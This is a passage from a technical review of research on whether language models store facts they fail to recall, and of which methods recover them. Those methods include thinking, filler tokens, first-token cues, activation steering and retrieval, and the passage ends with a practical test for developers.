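| Stored facts not directly recalled (percent) | All four questions | Original direction only | Reversed only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 53 | 27 | 37 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 17 | 26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26 | 13 | 19 |

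About half of the gap disappears in each case, but the remainder is still substantial. GPT-5 could complete the original passage but failed the plain question, in at least one of two phrasings, for about one stored fact in six. That is probably a better estimate than one in three of the share of stored facts it fails to recall, at least for users who ask questions in the usual direction. The larger figure matters to users who ask in the reverse direction, such as someone who knows the club and wants the band.

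Phrasing seems to matter less than direction. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests of whether models do better with wording close to the original article than with conversational wording, and none showed a significant difference. But these tests compare average scores, so a model could fail on different facts under each wording without affecting the result. The gap between storage and recall also doesn't depend on the pass mark of 0.5. When the researchers required every gradable response to be correct, GPT-5 still passed the storage test for about 91 percent of the facts and directly recalled 47 percent.

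The storage test may also count some educated guesses as stored knowledge. The researchers tried to exclude guessable facts, but a more direct check would test a model on facts that became public after its training ended, since any it got right would have to be guesses.

Gekhman and colleagues' ranking test has a similar problem, because recognising an answer can require less knowledge than producing it. To rank "Volvo Buses" first, a model only needs a reason to prefer it to five other names. A model that had stored that the B58 is a bus, but not who makes it, might favour the one candidate with "Buses" in it. Their questions about spouses and authors offer fewer such clues, though a name can still fit a person's country or period better than the other candidates.

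### Do probes find anything that the output lacks?

Some researchers look for unstated facts in a model's output probabilities. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, counted how often the right answer appeared among a model's most probable tokens. On questions from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, LLaMA3-8B ranked the right answer first 17.2 percent of the time, in the top five 57.9 percent, and in the top 50 more than 80 percent.

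These figures almost certainly overstate what the model had stored, because a token counts as a match if it shares three consecutive letters with the answer, as "the" does with "Netherlands". The rule seems far too lenient even for the top token alone, since the same model's greedy answers were right less than 10 percent of the time on each part of the dataset. When Tao and colleagues blocked the reply "unsure", which their prompt allowed, the model's accuracy on the most popular DBpedia entities rose from 9.8 to 13.6 percent. It had been declining some questions that it could answer, but the gain is much smaller than the count of top tokens would suggest. Blocking the reply helped LLaMA3-70B much more, raising its accuracy from 11.2 to 23.0 percent.

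*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) is a more careful study of output scores that tests whether probes are necessary. It asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a list of premises. The model answered yes every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50 percent, because half of them did. A probe on the model's activations distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964.

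Most of this apparently hidden knowledge was visible in the output. The difference between the model's logits for "YES" and "NO" separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887. The "YES" logit was always higher, but generally by a wider margin when the conclusion was valid. Moving the threshold between yes and no by an amount estimated from other problems raised accuracy to 81 percent. In the 8-billion-weight version, the probe's AUC advantage over the logits shrank to 0.008.

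Villuri and colleagues also found that a probe could do well for the wrong reason. When they removed the premises, a probe still detected valid conclusions with an AUC of 0.817, because many of the invalid ones sounded less plausible. In a separate test, in which models wrote their own conclusions, ten surface features of the text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did.

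A badly placed threshold cannot explain Gekhman and colleagues' results, because adding the same amount to every candidate's score leaves their order unchanged, and K depends only on the order. The broader criticism does apply. Their definition of hidden knowledge requires an internal score to beat every possible external score, but they tested only three external scores. None of those was trained, while the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions. A fairer comparison would use a classifier trained on the same questions but given only output probabilities, which might well close Llama's 14 percent gap. Gemma's 57 percent gap would be harder to close, and Villuri and colleagues' results offer little guidance on how much would remain, because their logic problems require no recall of facts.

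Another criticism concerns probes that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested whether such probes detect anything specific to the model. They trained some probes on the model's own activations and others on those of other models reading the same question. The main tests used three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. On full sets of factual questions, probes trained on another model's activations did about as well as probes trained on the model's own for two of the three. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of questions, so a probe could do well just by recognising questions that most models get wrong.

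To remove this shortcut, Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, a model's own activations had a small advantage in all three factual datasets and none in mathematics. After they added a 32-billion-weight model to the comparison, the advantage on TriviaQA was 0.015 to 0.034 in AUC, averaged over layers, or about two or three more pairs ordered correctly in every hundred. On Mintaka, another set of factual questions, only one of the four models kept a statistically significant advantage.

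The advantage was close to zero in the early layers and began to grow about a quarter of the way through the network. This is consistent with each model retrieving its own stored facts as it processes the question. A probe that predicts whether recall will succeed could help a system decide when to abstain, but it would be of little use for finding the right name, because it does not identify the answer. This criticism applies less to Gekhman and colleagues' ranking test, which compares answers to the same question, so the question's difficulty cannot favour one answer over another.

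### Facts that appeared once in training

All of these tests infer storage without checking whether the fact was in the training data. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, could check, because they used OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers published the training text. They searched it for the names of people, places and other entities, and wrote four-option questions about names that appeared very often and names that appeared exactly once. They also trained probes to separate right from wrong answers:

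| Model and names | Accuracy (percent) | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, seen once | 53.6 | 84.3 |
| 7B, common | 86.5 | 82.3 |
| 32B, seen once | 68.2 | 84.3 |
| 32B, common | 92.2 | 72.3 |

Ye and colleagues interpret the first row as evidence that the smaller model had stored rare facts that it failed to express. They also say that the two measures are not directly comparable. In the last row, the larger model's probe score for common names is 20 points below its accuracy, so treating the difference as hidden knowledge would give a negative amount. They therefore compare ranks. Among their test conditions, rare names ranked 9th by probe score and 23rd by accuracy for the 7-billion-weight model. Ranks remove the difference in scale, but a probe score still measures how easily a classifier can separate right answers from wrong ones, which may not reflect how many facts the model has stored.

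The accuracy figures are more informative on their own. If the smaller model guessed blindly whenever it could not identify the answer, its score of 53.6 percent would mean that it identified about 38 percent of the answers without guessing. The true share is probably lower, because a model can often rule out an implausible option. On questions about events after its training ended, the same model scored 33 to 34 percent, above the 25 percent expected from blind guessing, even though Ye and colleagues had removed every question that any of their models could answer without options. Still, the result suggests that models can retain some facts from very little exposure, and the larger model's score of 68.2 percent shows that it either stored more of these facts or expressed more of what it had stored.

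Ye and colleagues counted only exact names, so they would have missed mentions of a person by nickname, and a name that appears thousands of times may appear with the relevant fact only once. OLMo's public training text would allow a more direct test. Researchers could take the one document that mentions a name, cut it off just before the fact, and see whether the model completes it. If the model completed the passage but failed the question, it would have stored the fact without being able to recall it when asked, and the researchers would know which text it had learned the fact from.

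## Which inference-time methods bring stored facts out?

Lowering the temperature or contrasting two predictions only adjusts scores that the network has already calculated. Other inference-time methods make the network calculate again with more text to work through, a hint about the answer, or an altered activation. These methods provide the best evidence that stored facts can be recovered, although several of the most striking results require the researcher to already know the answer.

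### Thinking about a question that has no steps

Thinking helps with mathematics because a model can split a problem into parts, but it is less obvious why thinking should help with a question such as who wrote a certain book. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Thinking to Recall* with three models that can answer with thinking switched on or off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The weights are the same in both modes, so any difference comes from the extra text. Without web search, the models answered 1,000 difficult short factual questions from SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers.

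For each question and mode, the researchers drew 100 answers and computed pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If c of n answers are right,

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With two right answers in 100, pass@1 is 2 percent and pass@10 is 19 percent.

High values of k help to separate sharpening from recovery. An answer with a probability of 5 percent turns up in 100 samples more than 99 percent of the time, so raising its probability to 50 percent improves pass@1 a great deal and pass@100 hardly at all. Raising an answer's probability from 0.1 percent to 2 percent, however, increases its chance of turning up in 100 samples from about 10 percent to 87 percent. Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both sets of questions, and the gap often widened as k grew. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, thinking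 nearly doubled pass@k at some values of k. If thinking only sharpened, the curves with and without thinking should have converged as k grew.

The Qwen result probably overstates the benefit of thinking. Gekhman and colleagues sampled from the most probable tokens that made up 95 percent of the total probability with thinking on, but only 80 percent with thinking off. Qwen's developers recommend these settings, but the stricter cut-off removes the improbable answers that pass@100 is meant to find. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same settings in both modes and still improved with thinking, so the cut-off can't explain the whole effect.

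Breaking questions into parts doesn't seem to explain the gain either. In SimpleQA Verified, 903 questions need only one fact. Questions labelled as needing several steps or some reasoning did not gain more than the rest, though there were too few of them for a precise comparison.

### Filler text and related facts

One possible explanation is that the extra text lets the network do more computation, whatever the text contains. To test this on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the model's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. This filler can't state a fact or record a conclusion, but it adds positions at which the network computes activations, and the answer can draw on those activations through attention.

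The filler helped. One question was when the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington. Without thinking, the model answered 2019. With thinking, it gave the correct year, 2018, even though the thinking did little except restate the question and plan a web search it couldn't run. It also answered 2018 with filler of the same length.

A model might do better in thinking mode simply because its developers trained it mostly in that mode. A single copy of the filler sentence controls for this, since it keeps the mode but adds almost no computation. It helped less than the full-length filler, and in the Pennington example the answer was still wrong. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit of adding filler grew until the input was about 2,000 tokens long and then declined.

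| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one attempt (percent right) | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 20.6 | 45.7 |
| Filler in place of thinking | 26.2 | 55.4 |
| Thinking on | 27.9 | 56.9 |
| Thinking on, only where it states facts | 30.2 | 58.4 |
| Thinking on, only where all those facts are correct | 31.3 | 59.8 |

The last three rows leave out 25 questions from SimpleQA Verified and 39 from EntityQuestions, so they are not quite comparable with the first two. Even so, filler seems to account for most of the improvement on a single attempt. Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of thinking to its content, but they measure that benefit mainly by pass@k over many attempts, where filler never matched real thinking. For a user who asks once, the content may matter less than they suggest.

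They attribute the content's share of the gain to factual priming, in which recalling related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve. To test this, they had a second model extract the facts from each stretch of thinking and delete any that repeated the question or gave its answer. They then put the remaining facts in Gemini 2.5 Flash's prompt, with thinking off. This recovered most of the gain in pass@k and did considerably better than filler of the same length. When the facts replaced the thinking instead, with thinking mode on, the model matched its full performance on EntityQuestions with far less text.

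For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model without thinking answered "Jitari Malla". With thinking, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king, gave the model the rest of the list and switched thinking off. It again answered Birendra. When given meaningless text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. In *Thinking to recall*, a shorter account of the same work, Gekhman and Herzig (2026) describe the listed kings as stepping stones.

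The example is not quite typical, because finding the tenth king by counting takes several steps, and a list of the first nine narrows down the answer. Lists for other questions could also reveal the answer, since the filter kept facts that mentioned the right answer without linking it to the question. With a stricter filter that removed every fact mentioning the answer, the lists helped less, but still much more than filler. The facts in each list came from the model's own thinking, so any information they added was already in its weights or followed from what was there.

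### When the model invents a stepping stone

A model that writes its own hints can write false ones. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in each stretch of thinking. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was right 41.4 percent of the time when all the facts were correct and 26.4 percent when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 percent.

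Much of that difference comes from the questions, because a model tends to invent more about obscure people and is also less likely to know the answers to questions about them. The researchers therefore compared samples for the same question, using only questions with at least ten samples containing an invented fact and ten containing only correct ones. They plotted accuracy after an invented fact against accuracy after correct facts, and the fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where a slope of 1 would mean no effect. If such a line passes near the origin, accuracy on a question falls from 70 percent after correct facts to about 60 percent after an invented one, which is a much smaller drop than the one from 71 to 32. The invented facts may not cause all of even this smaller drop, since the researchers did not insert false facts into otherwise sound thinking. An invented fact could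 be a sign that retrieval was already going badly.

The last two rows of the table estimate what a system could gain by discarding some of its thinking. Keeping only samples that state a fact adds 2.3 and 1.5 points and needs no outside source. Keeping only samples whose facts are all correct adds another 1.1 and 1.4 points, but this requires a web search to check the facts, and a system that can look up every intermediate fact could usually look up the answer as well.

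Models may also not reason about factual questions in the most useful way. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested four reasoning models on TriviaQA and Natural Questions and found that explicitly telling them to think step by step helped, although the same models don't need this instruction for mathematics. Reinforcement learning on such questions also helped. It changes the weights, so it is training, but its purpose is to teach the model to retrieve facts it has already stored.

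### Does storage predict recovery?

A model that answers correctly only after thinking may have inferred or guessed the answer rather than retrieved a stored fact. Calderon and colleagues can check whether the fact was stored, because their test for storage never uses thinking. In the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but did not recall directly. The rate was only 5 to 20 percent for facts they had not stored (one figure caption gives 5 to 15).

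Thinking recovered 64 percent of the facts that GPT-5 had stored but failed to recall, or about 460 of the 2,150 facts in the benchmark. A result like this would refute the claim that decoding recovers little beyond what a model already says, because thinking recovered hundreds of facts from the weights, and a separate test shows that they were stored there. If thinking worked mainly by guessing, its success should have depended much less on whether the model had stored the fact.

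The comparison is not perfectly fair, because recall requires right answers to all four questions. Some of the recovered facts needed only one more right answer, while a model that has not stored a fact will probably fail all four. A better test would compare stored and unstored facts that started with the same number of right answers. The sample of unstored facts is also small, since GPT-5 had failed to store only about 100 of the facts, and thinking produced the answers to about 17 of those. The comparison also doesn't rule out inference, because a model that lacks one fact about an obscure band may lack the related facts it would need to work out the answer.

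Thinking also made it harder for the models to recall some facts that they had recalled without it. The recovery rates exclude these losses, but Calderon and colleagues say the resulting overestimate is slight.

They also considered whether thinking just makes answers more varied, which would raise the chance that one of eight is right. If so, the model should get more questions right occasionally but fewer right nearly every time. For GPT-5 and the Gemini models, both measures rose. The three larger Gemma3 models, which weren't trained to think and did so only because the prompt told them to, got fewer questions right nearly every time. The published profiles imply that thinking recovered about 21 percent of the stored facts that Gemma3-27B had failed to recall, a third of GPT-5's rate. Training to think may explain the difference, but the models also differ in size and data.

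Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare stored facts by 20 points and of popular ones by 11. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on questions in the original order, which cut the gap between them from 9 points to 2. A method that only reorders the top few tokens would have had trouble narrowing the gap this much, because the answer to a reversed question is often not among those tokens.

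### One token of help

Some recall failures happen at the very start of the answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave models the first token of the correct answer and let them complete it. They tested 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and WebQuestions, excluding single-token answers.

The cue corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. It corrected 46 percent of Llama-3.1 8B's 4,628 errors, but made 5.5 percent of the model's right answers wrong. Sok and colleagues also had the model attempt each question 16 times with step-by-step reasoning. The cue corrected 59.9 percent of the errors on questions where at least one attempt was right, and 26.6 percent on questions where none was. The figures for Llama-3.1 70B showed a similar split, at 61.0 and 33.8 percent.

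The two methods, one of which uses no outside hint, tend to recover the same answers. This could be partly because some questions are easier than others by any method. Sok and colleagues treat success in any of the 16 attempts as a sign that the model had stored the fact, and credit this criterion to Calderon and colleagues. But Calderon and colleagues' own test of storage excludes thinking, and with 16 attempts, a lucky guess is a serious possibility.

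The larger problem is that the cue may reveal enough for the model to guess the answer without having stored it. A token from Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 can carry up to 17 bits of information. It usually carries less, and on these English questions the first token averages about three letters. But someone who has no idea which city hosted the 1900 Olympics could guess Paris from just the letter P.

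Sok and colleagues ran several controls. A random first token made every model worse. So did the model's own most probable wrong token, which narrows the choice of answers in the same way as the right one does:

| Llama-3.1 8B (percent right) | No cue | Right first token | Plausible wrong token |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 66.3 | 86.1 | 51.7 |
| Natural Questions | 35.4 | 58.2 | 27.4 |
| WebQuestions | 38.9 | 53.9 | 30.6 |

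These results show that the token has to be right, but not that the model had stored the answer, because a wrong first letter would also mislead someone who was only guessing.

A crossed-cue test comes closer to separating the two. The researchers chose questions for which the correct first token was not among the model's likely candidates, then paired those with the same type of answer, such as a city. They tested each question with its own correct first token and with its partner's, so every token served as both a right and a wrong start. They then compared cases in which the model had assigned both starts about the same probability. If the cue worked only as a clue, the model should have completed both with equal confidence. Llama-3.1 8B was more confident after the right start for 66.7 percent of the questions, and the other three models for 60 to 65 percent, compared with 50 percent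 expected by chance.

That is good evidence of some recognition, but not of much. A model that recognised a third of the right starts and guessed at random on the rest would score 66.7 percent. Some of the preference could also come from general plausibility. If a question is about a book by a Colombian novelist and the answer starts with "Gar", a model may confidently continue with "García" without having stored who wrote the book.

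A usable method has to find the right start without access to the answer. For Llama-3.1 8B, Sok and colleagues tried 36 possible first characters for each question and used the model's own confidence to select among the completed answers. The candidates included a right answer for two-thirds of the questions, but the gain was no larger than that from beam search, a standard method that extends several partial answers in parallel and returns the most probable one. The model usually completed the right start more confidently than most alternatives, but less confidently than its own wrong answer. Producing a right answer is often easier than identifying it among the candidates, as was also the case when a probe chose among 1,000 samples.

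The cue produced correct answers that contrastive decoding can't. It corrected about two-thirds of the errors in which the right first token ranked second to fifth, and somewhat under a third of those in which that token ranked below 1,000th. A plausibility mask would nearly always have removed tokens ranked that low.

### Using a probe to correct the model's choice

Interventions on activations can also make the network recalculate, but they differ in what they recover and in how much help they need. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, start from the observation that a probe can sometimes identify the right option when the model chooses a wrong one. Their method, KAPPA, trains two probes on the same activations. The knowledge probe learns which option is right, and the prediction probe learns which option the model will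 choose. The method then moves the activation h to

h′ = h + W(WᵀW)⁻¹(αa − b),

where W holds the prediction probe's weights, a and b are the option scores from the knowledge and prediction probes, and α sets the strength. This is the smallest shift that makes the prediction probe's scores equal to α times the knowledge probe's. Suppose the knowledge probe scores a true option 2 and a myth −1, while the prediction probe scores them −1 and 1. With α = 1, the shift changes the second pair of scores to 2 and −1, and the later layers should then favour the true option. Unlike the constant vector in inference-time intervention, this shift is different for every question.

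On TruthfulQA, KAPPA raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 56.7 to 73.5 percent. Ordinary steering raised it to 62.3 percent, and DoLa lowered it to 55.6 percent. KAPPA used 2,208 labelled examples for training and 1,104 more to choose its settings. These examples included repeats of the same question with its options in different orders. KAPPA still beat the unmodified model with only a tenth of the training examples.

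The knowledge probe on its own scored 76.3 percent, so a developer who wanted the right option could read it from the probe instead of intervening on the model. The more serious limitation is that the probe found little to recover on tests of knowledge. For Llama 3.1 8B, it beat the model by 3.4 points on the humanities part of MMLU. On the social science and STEM parts, and on two other science benchmarks, it was never more than 0.2 points ahead.

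The large gains came where the model's errors were due to its answering tendencies. In a benchmark on social bias, about half of the questions give too little information to answer, so the right choice is "undetermined". Llama chose that option in only 13 to 27 percent of cases, depending on the topic, while the probe chose it in 38 to 51 percent. KAPPA raised accuracy on the questions about age from 59.9 to 76.8 percent by improving when the model withheld judgement, but it recovered no facts. When Qwen2.5-7B had to write its own answers to TruthfulQA questions, the gain shrank to 2.5 points, from 41.7 to 44.2 percent.

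### Facts that get lost in translation

Questions in other languages provide better evidence of recovered facts. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked 2,862 facts by hand, such as the main religion of Thailand, in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. They then traced Llama-3.2-3B's predictions layer by layer. When the model answered a Japanese prompt correctly, the English answer typically became the top prediction around layer 21, and the Japanese answer overtook it only in the last few layers. The model seems to retrieve the fact in English and then translate it.

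The model can fail either to find the answer in English or to translate it. In 21.7 percent of the errors that Lu and colleagues examined, the model found the right English answer, but its translation never ranked first. In the rest, the model had not found the English answer either. Translation should have been the easier step, since the model got 56.1 percent right when asked only to translate the answers, compared with 21.3 percent on the original factual prompts.

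A vector added to the model's activations at layer 21 is meant to correct the translation step. It is the average activation on translation prompts minus the average on factual prompts. When the model had found the right English answer, the vector raised the share of correct final answers from 39.6 to 67.7 percent. A second vector, derived from prompts that contain worked examples, strengthens the retrieval step. With both vectors, accuracy rose by 19 points on average across the languages, and by 37.6 points in the language with the lowest accuracy.

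One constant vector can work here because the missing signal, to translate, is the same for every question. The method does use outside help, since the researchers needed the correct English answers to write the translation prompts and a validation set to choose the layer. But the method averages this information over all the languages and types of fact, and an average can hardly convey the religion of one country, so most of the recovered information must have been in the weights.

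A user can instead translate the question into English and the answer back, but Lu and colleagues report that their vectors did better than this on held-out tasks. Worked examples in the prompt, which require no access to the activations, also brought the retrieval step closer to its performance in English.

### Running a late result through earlier layers

A model can also know two facts and fail to combine them. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model has to find John Lennon and then his wife, Yoko Ono. Using six Llama and Pythia models, they selected cases where a model answered each half correctly but failed on the combination. They also removed prompts that a model could answer with part of the question missing, since it might have got those right through a loose association, such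 as the one between the song and Ono.

The first answer usually appeared in the early layers, at the last word of "the performer of Imagine", and the second answer appeared later, at the end of the prompt. By the time the model reaches Lennon's name, it may have already passed the only layers where a fact about him is available. In Llama 3 8B, the first answer became readable at layer 9 on average when the final answer was right and at layer 12 when it was wrong. But in two of the six models, it appeared slightly earlier in the failed cases.

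If the model fails because it computes a result in too late a layer, moving that result to an earlier layer should help. Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching, which copies an activation from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position and lets the network continue from there. The method uses the model's existing weights and activations, and needs no training or labelled examples. In up to 66 percent of the failed cases, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer.

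That figure is an upper limit, because the pair of layers is chosen using the right answer. A network with 32 layers has 496 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, and the method is counted as successful if any one of them gives the right answer. Some of those successes may be luck, just as random noise sometimes shifted other models towards the right answer. In practice, a developer would have to pick a pair in advance or find a way to recognise the right answer among hundreds of candidates.

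Thinking is a simpler way to send a result back to the early layers. Once the model has written "John Lennon", the name enters the network again at the first layer, leaving only a question the model could already answer.

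## When should one scale pretraining, add retrieval or change decoding?

Thinking can recover stored facts, but no amount of it will supply a birthday that the model never saw. Which remedy is worth paying for depends on why the model gives wrong answers:

| Cause of the wrong answer | Remedies that fit |
|---|---|
| The model never stored the fact | More pretraining, or a document that contains the fact |
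| The model stored the fact but can't recall it when asked | Thinking, better tuning, or a document |
| The right answer scores just below a wrong one | Thinking, a document, or possibly a different decoding rule |
| Nothing the system can consult contains the answer | Abstention |

Calderon and colleagues recommend larger models or more data for facts that a model hasn't stored, and better tuning or inference-time methods for facts that it has stored but can't recall. Misranked answers are mostly a mild form of failed recall, and a rule that reorders the top few tokens can fix only this form.

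### A thousand facts

The knowledge profiles that Calderon and colleagues published put a ceiling on what each remedy could gain. Here they are scaled to 1,000 Wikipedia facts, where a model knows a fact only if it answers all four questions about it:

| Per 1,000 facts | Gemma3-27B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Known without thinking | 362 | 616 |
| Added by thinking | 91 | 223 |
| Most that perfect recall could then add | 316 | 122 |
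| Most that storing every missing fact could then add | 231 | 40 |
| Most that search could add instead | 547 | 162 |

GPT-5's figures add up to slightly more than 1,000 because of rounding, and the totals with thinking are slight overestimates.

For both models, perfect recall would add more facts than perfect storage. Recall's advantage is larger than the table shows, because a model won't recall every new fact it stores. With thinking on, Gemma3-27B recalls 448 of its 764 stored facts, or 59 percent. If it stored the 231 missing facts and recalled them at the same rate, it would recall about 135 more. GPT-5 recalls 87 percent of its stored facts, so storing its 40 missing facts would add about 35 at that rate. These estimates may be too high, because the missing facts are probably obscure and obscure facts are harder to recall.

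A better decoding rule could add right answers only among the 316 facts that Gemma3-27B has stored but can't recall. Contrastive methods have gained very little so far. PruneCD's best gain on ordinary trivia questions was 0.6 points, which would be six facts in 1,000. Abstention adds no right answers, but Gemma3-27B could avoid errors on up to 547 facts if it declined exactly the questions it would get wrong.

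The gain from thinking may be much smaller on other questions. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on about 1,300 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. Across 30 models tested with and without thinking, thinking added 2.3 points on average, with results ranging from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17.3. GPT-5 improved only from 75.8 to 76.5 percent. Li asks one question per fact, so a model gets credit for facts it would miss if the question were reversed, which leaves less for thinking to recover. Some models also declined more questions with thinking on, and Li gives refusals no credit.

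Perfect recall would also hardly help with questions about a company's internal manuals, which a model has probably never seen.

### A test with a few hundred questions

Developers can estimate these shares for their own users' questions by adapting the published tests of storage and recall:

1. Write 300 short questions from typical documents, each with a single answer, and keep the passage behind each one. Add 50 questions about people or events that don't exist.
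2. Ask each of the 300 questions eight times with thinking off and an instruction always to answer. Questions that the model usually gets right need no remedy.
3. Ask the remaining questions with thinking on. If many answers become right, thinking is worth its cost.
4. For answers that are still wrong, show the model the source passage, cut off just before the answer. If the model completes it correctly, it has probably stored the fact, and better tuning might help.
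5. If the software reveals token probabilities, compare the right answer's probability with that of the model's wrong answer. A different decoding rule is worth trying only if the right answer is often a close second.
6. Put the complete passage in the prompt. If the model now answers correctly, retrieval should work as long as the search finds that passage. If it still fails, the problem lies in how it reads, and more documents won't solve it.
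7. Ask the 50 unanswerable questions and allow the model to decline. The share it answers anyway shows how readily it guesses.

Without the instruction in step 2, a model that often declines to answer can appear to know less than it does. The *SimpleQA Verified* page from Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82 percent of 1,000 questions when it received only the question, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2 percent. In August 2026, Epoch AI began adding an instruction not to abstain, after comparing nine versions of the wording on 12 models.

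The questions also need to be checked by hand. About 12 percent of the obscure questions that Li took from Wikidata, a public database, had ambiguous names, such as "Putnam" with no state. When Li tried a wider variety of obscure facts, 33 to 46 percent of the candidates failed a check against other web pages.

Three hundred questions are enough to choose between remedies but too few to compare similar decoding rules. If 150 answers are wrong and 30 percent of those concern facts the model hasn't stored, the 95 percent margin of error on that share is about 7 points. If a new decoding rule changes whether the answer is right on 10 percent of questions, the margin on the difference in accuracy is about 3.6 points, and it would take about 15,000 questions to distinguish a half-point gain from chance.

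### How many facts fit in the weights?

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, measured how much models store by training them from scratch on invented biographies, whose information content they could calculate. A birth date drawn from 12 months, 28 days and 200 years contains about 16 bits (log₂ 67,200). When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored about 2 bits per weight across a wide range of sizes and designs. At that rate, a birth date takes up about eight weights, and a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain. Li cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per weight for GPT-style models.

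Models use that capacity less efficiently when trained on ordinary data. With only 100 presentations of each fact, storage fell to about 1 bit per weight. It fell by a further factor of 20 when there were seven junk tokens for every useful one. Starting each useful passage with a marker, similar to a web page's domain name, reduced that loss to a factor of two. Compressing the finished model can also reduce capacity. Storing each weight in 8 bits had no effect, but 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits of knowledge per weight, so a heavily compressed model may have lost facts that no change in decoding can restore.

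Larger models store more facts. In the Gemma3 family, the share of unstored facts fell from 85 percent at 1 billion weights to 57 percent at 4 billion, 35 percent at 12 billion and 23 percent at 27 billion. Between successive sizes, the share fell by 47, 45 and 35 percentage points per tenfold increase in size, so the returns had only begun to diminish. Size may not explain all of the drop, because developers often train larger models on more text.

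Rare facts are harder for models to learn. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) uses a single formula to predict recall from model size and topic frequency. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes part of the difficulty to training, where rare facts produce few, noisy updates and common patterns take up capacity. Decoding can add to the problem by filtering out correct but rare tokens, as a plausibility mask may do.

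Li found that larger models are only slightly more accurate on the rarest facts. Across 93 open models, each tenfold increase in weights added about 16 points to overall accuracy and 30 points at the middle level of obscurity, but only 2 at the most obscure level. At a given size, newer models were not statistically significantly more accurate than older ones. The gain was 0.13 points a month, whereas the trend on reasoning tests would have implied 1.29 points. Li concludes that better training methods can compress skills into fewer weights, but not arbitrary facts.

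Both findings warrant caution. Li sorted the questions by which of six reference models could answer them, and dropped those that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. This selection favours a smooth rise with size. Newer models may also decline more questions, which would hide some progress over time. Still, a developer who needs obscure facts probably can't expect next year's model of the same size to recall many of them.

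### Why retrieval escapes the limit

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, prove that memorising arbitrary facts takes a number of weights proportional to the number of facts. A model with P weights of b bits each has at most 2^(bP) possible settings. Suppose it must be able to memorise any table that gives each of N people one of V possible birthplaces. There are V^N such tables, and each needs its own setting, so

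2^(bP) ≥ V^N, which means P ≥ N × log₂(V) / b.

Storing facts about twice as many people takes twice as many weights. Patterns in the facts, such as family members sharing a birthplace, reduce the number of weights needed, but that number still grows in proportion to the information the patterns don't explain.

A model that looks facts up needs to learn only a procedure, such as recognising that a question asks for a birthplace, copying the person's name into a query, and copying the result into its answer. Houliston and colleagues construct a network of at most eight layers that does this. Its size depends on how many kinds of fact the database holds, not on how many people are in it.

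The experiments testing the theory used very small models and invented biographies. Models that had to memorise the facts needed about eight extra weights for each extra fact, or roughly 1 bit per weight, since the facts averaged 7.8 bits. Models with access to a database stopped needing more weights at about 1,000 facts. With fewer facts, they tended to memorise the database instead of learning to query it, and on a new database they did worse than a rule that always gives the same answer.

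Houliston and colleagues also tuned existing models, with up to 8 billion weights, on as many as 50,000 invented facts. Memorising the facts lowered the models' scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings for a passage, and small models' scores fell most. Learning to query a database took fewer than 20 training steps and barely changed the scores. Tuning is therefore a poor way to add many facts, even when it is a good way to improve recall.

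The proof assumes a database that returns the right value whenever the query is correct, which a web search doesn't guarantee. Retrieval can still work very well without such a database. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, built a document store from open pretraining datasets. The tuned 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model answered 1.5 percent of SimpleQA's questions correctly by itself and 74.0 percent with retrieved passages.

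Retrieval also helps with text that the model has already trained on. In another experiment, Fang and colleagues trained models of several sizes and let them search their own training datasets while answering MMLU questions. Matching the improvement by pretraining alone would have taken 4.9 times as much computation on average, and 2.9 times as much for the largest model.

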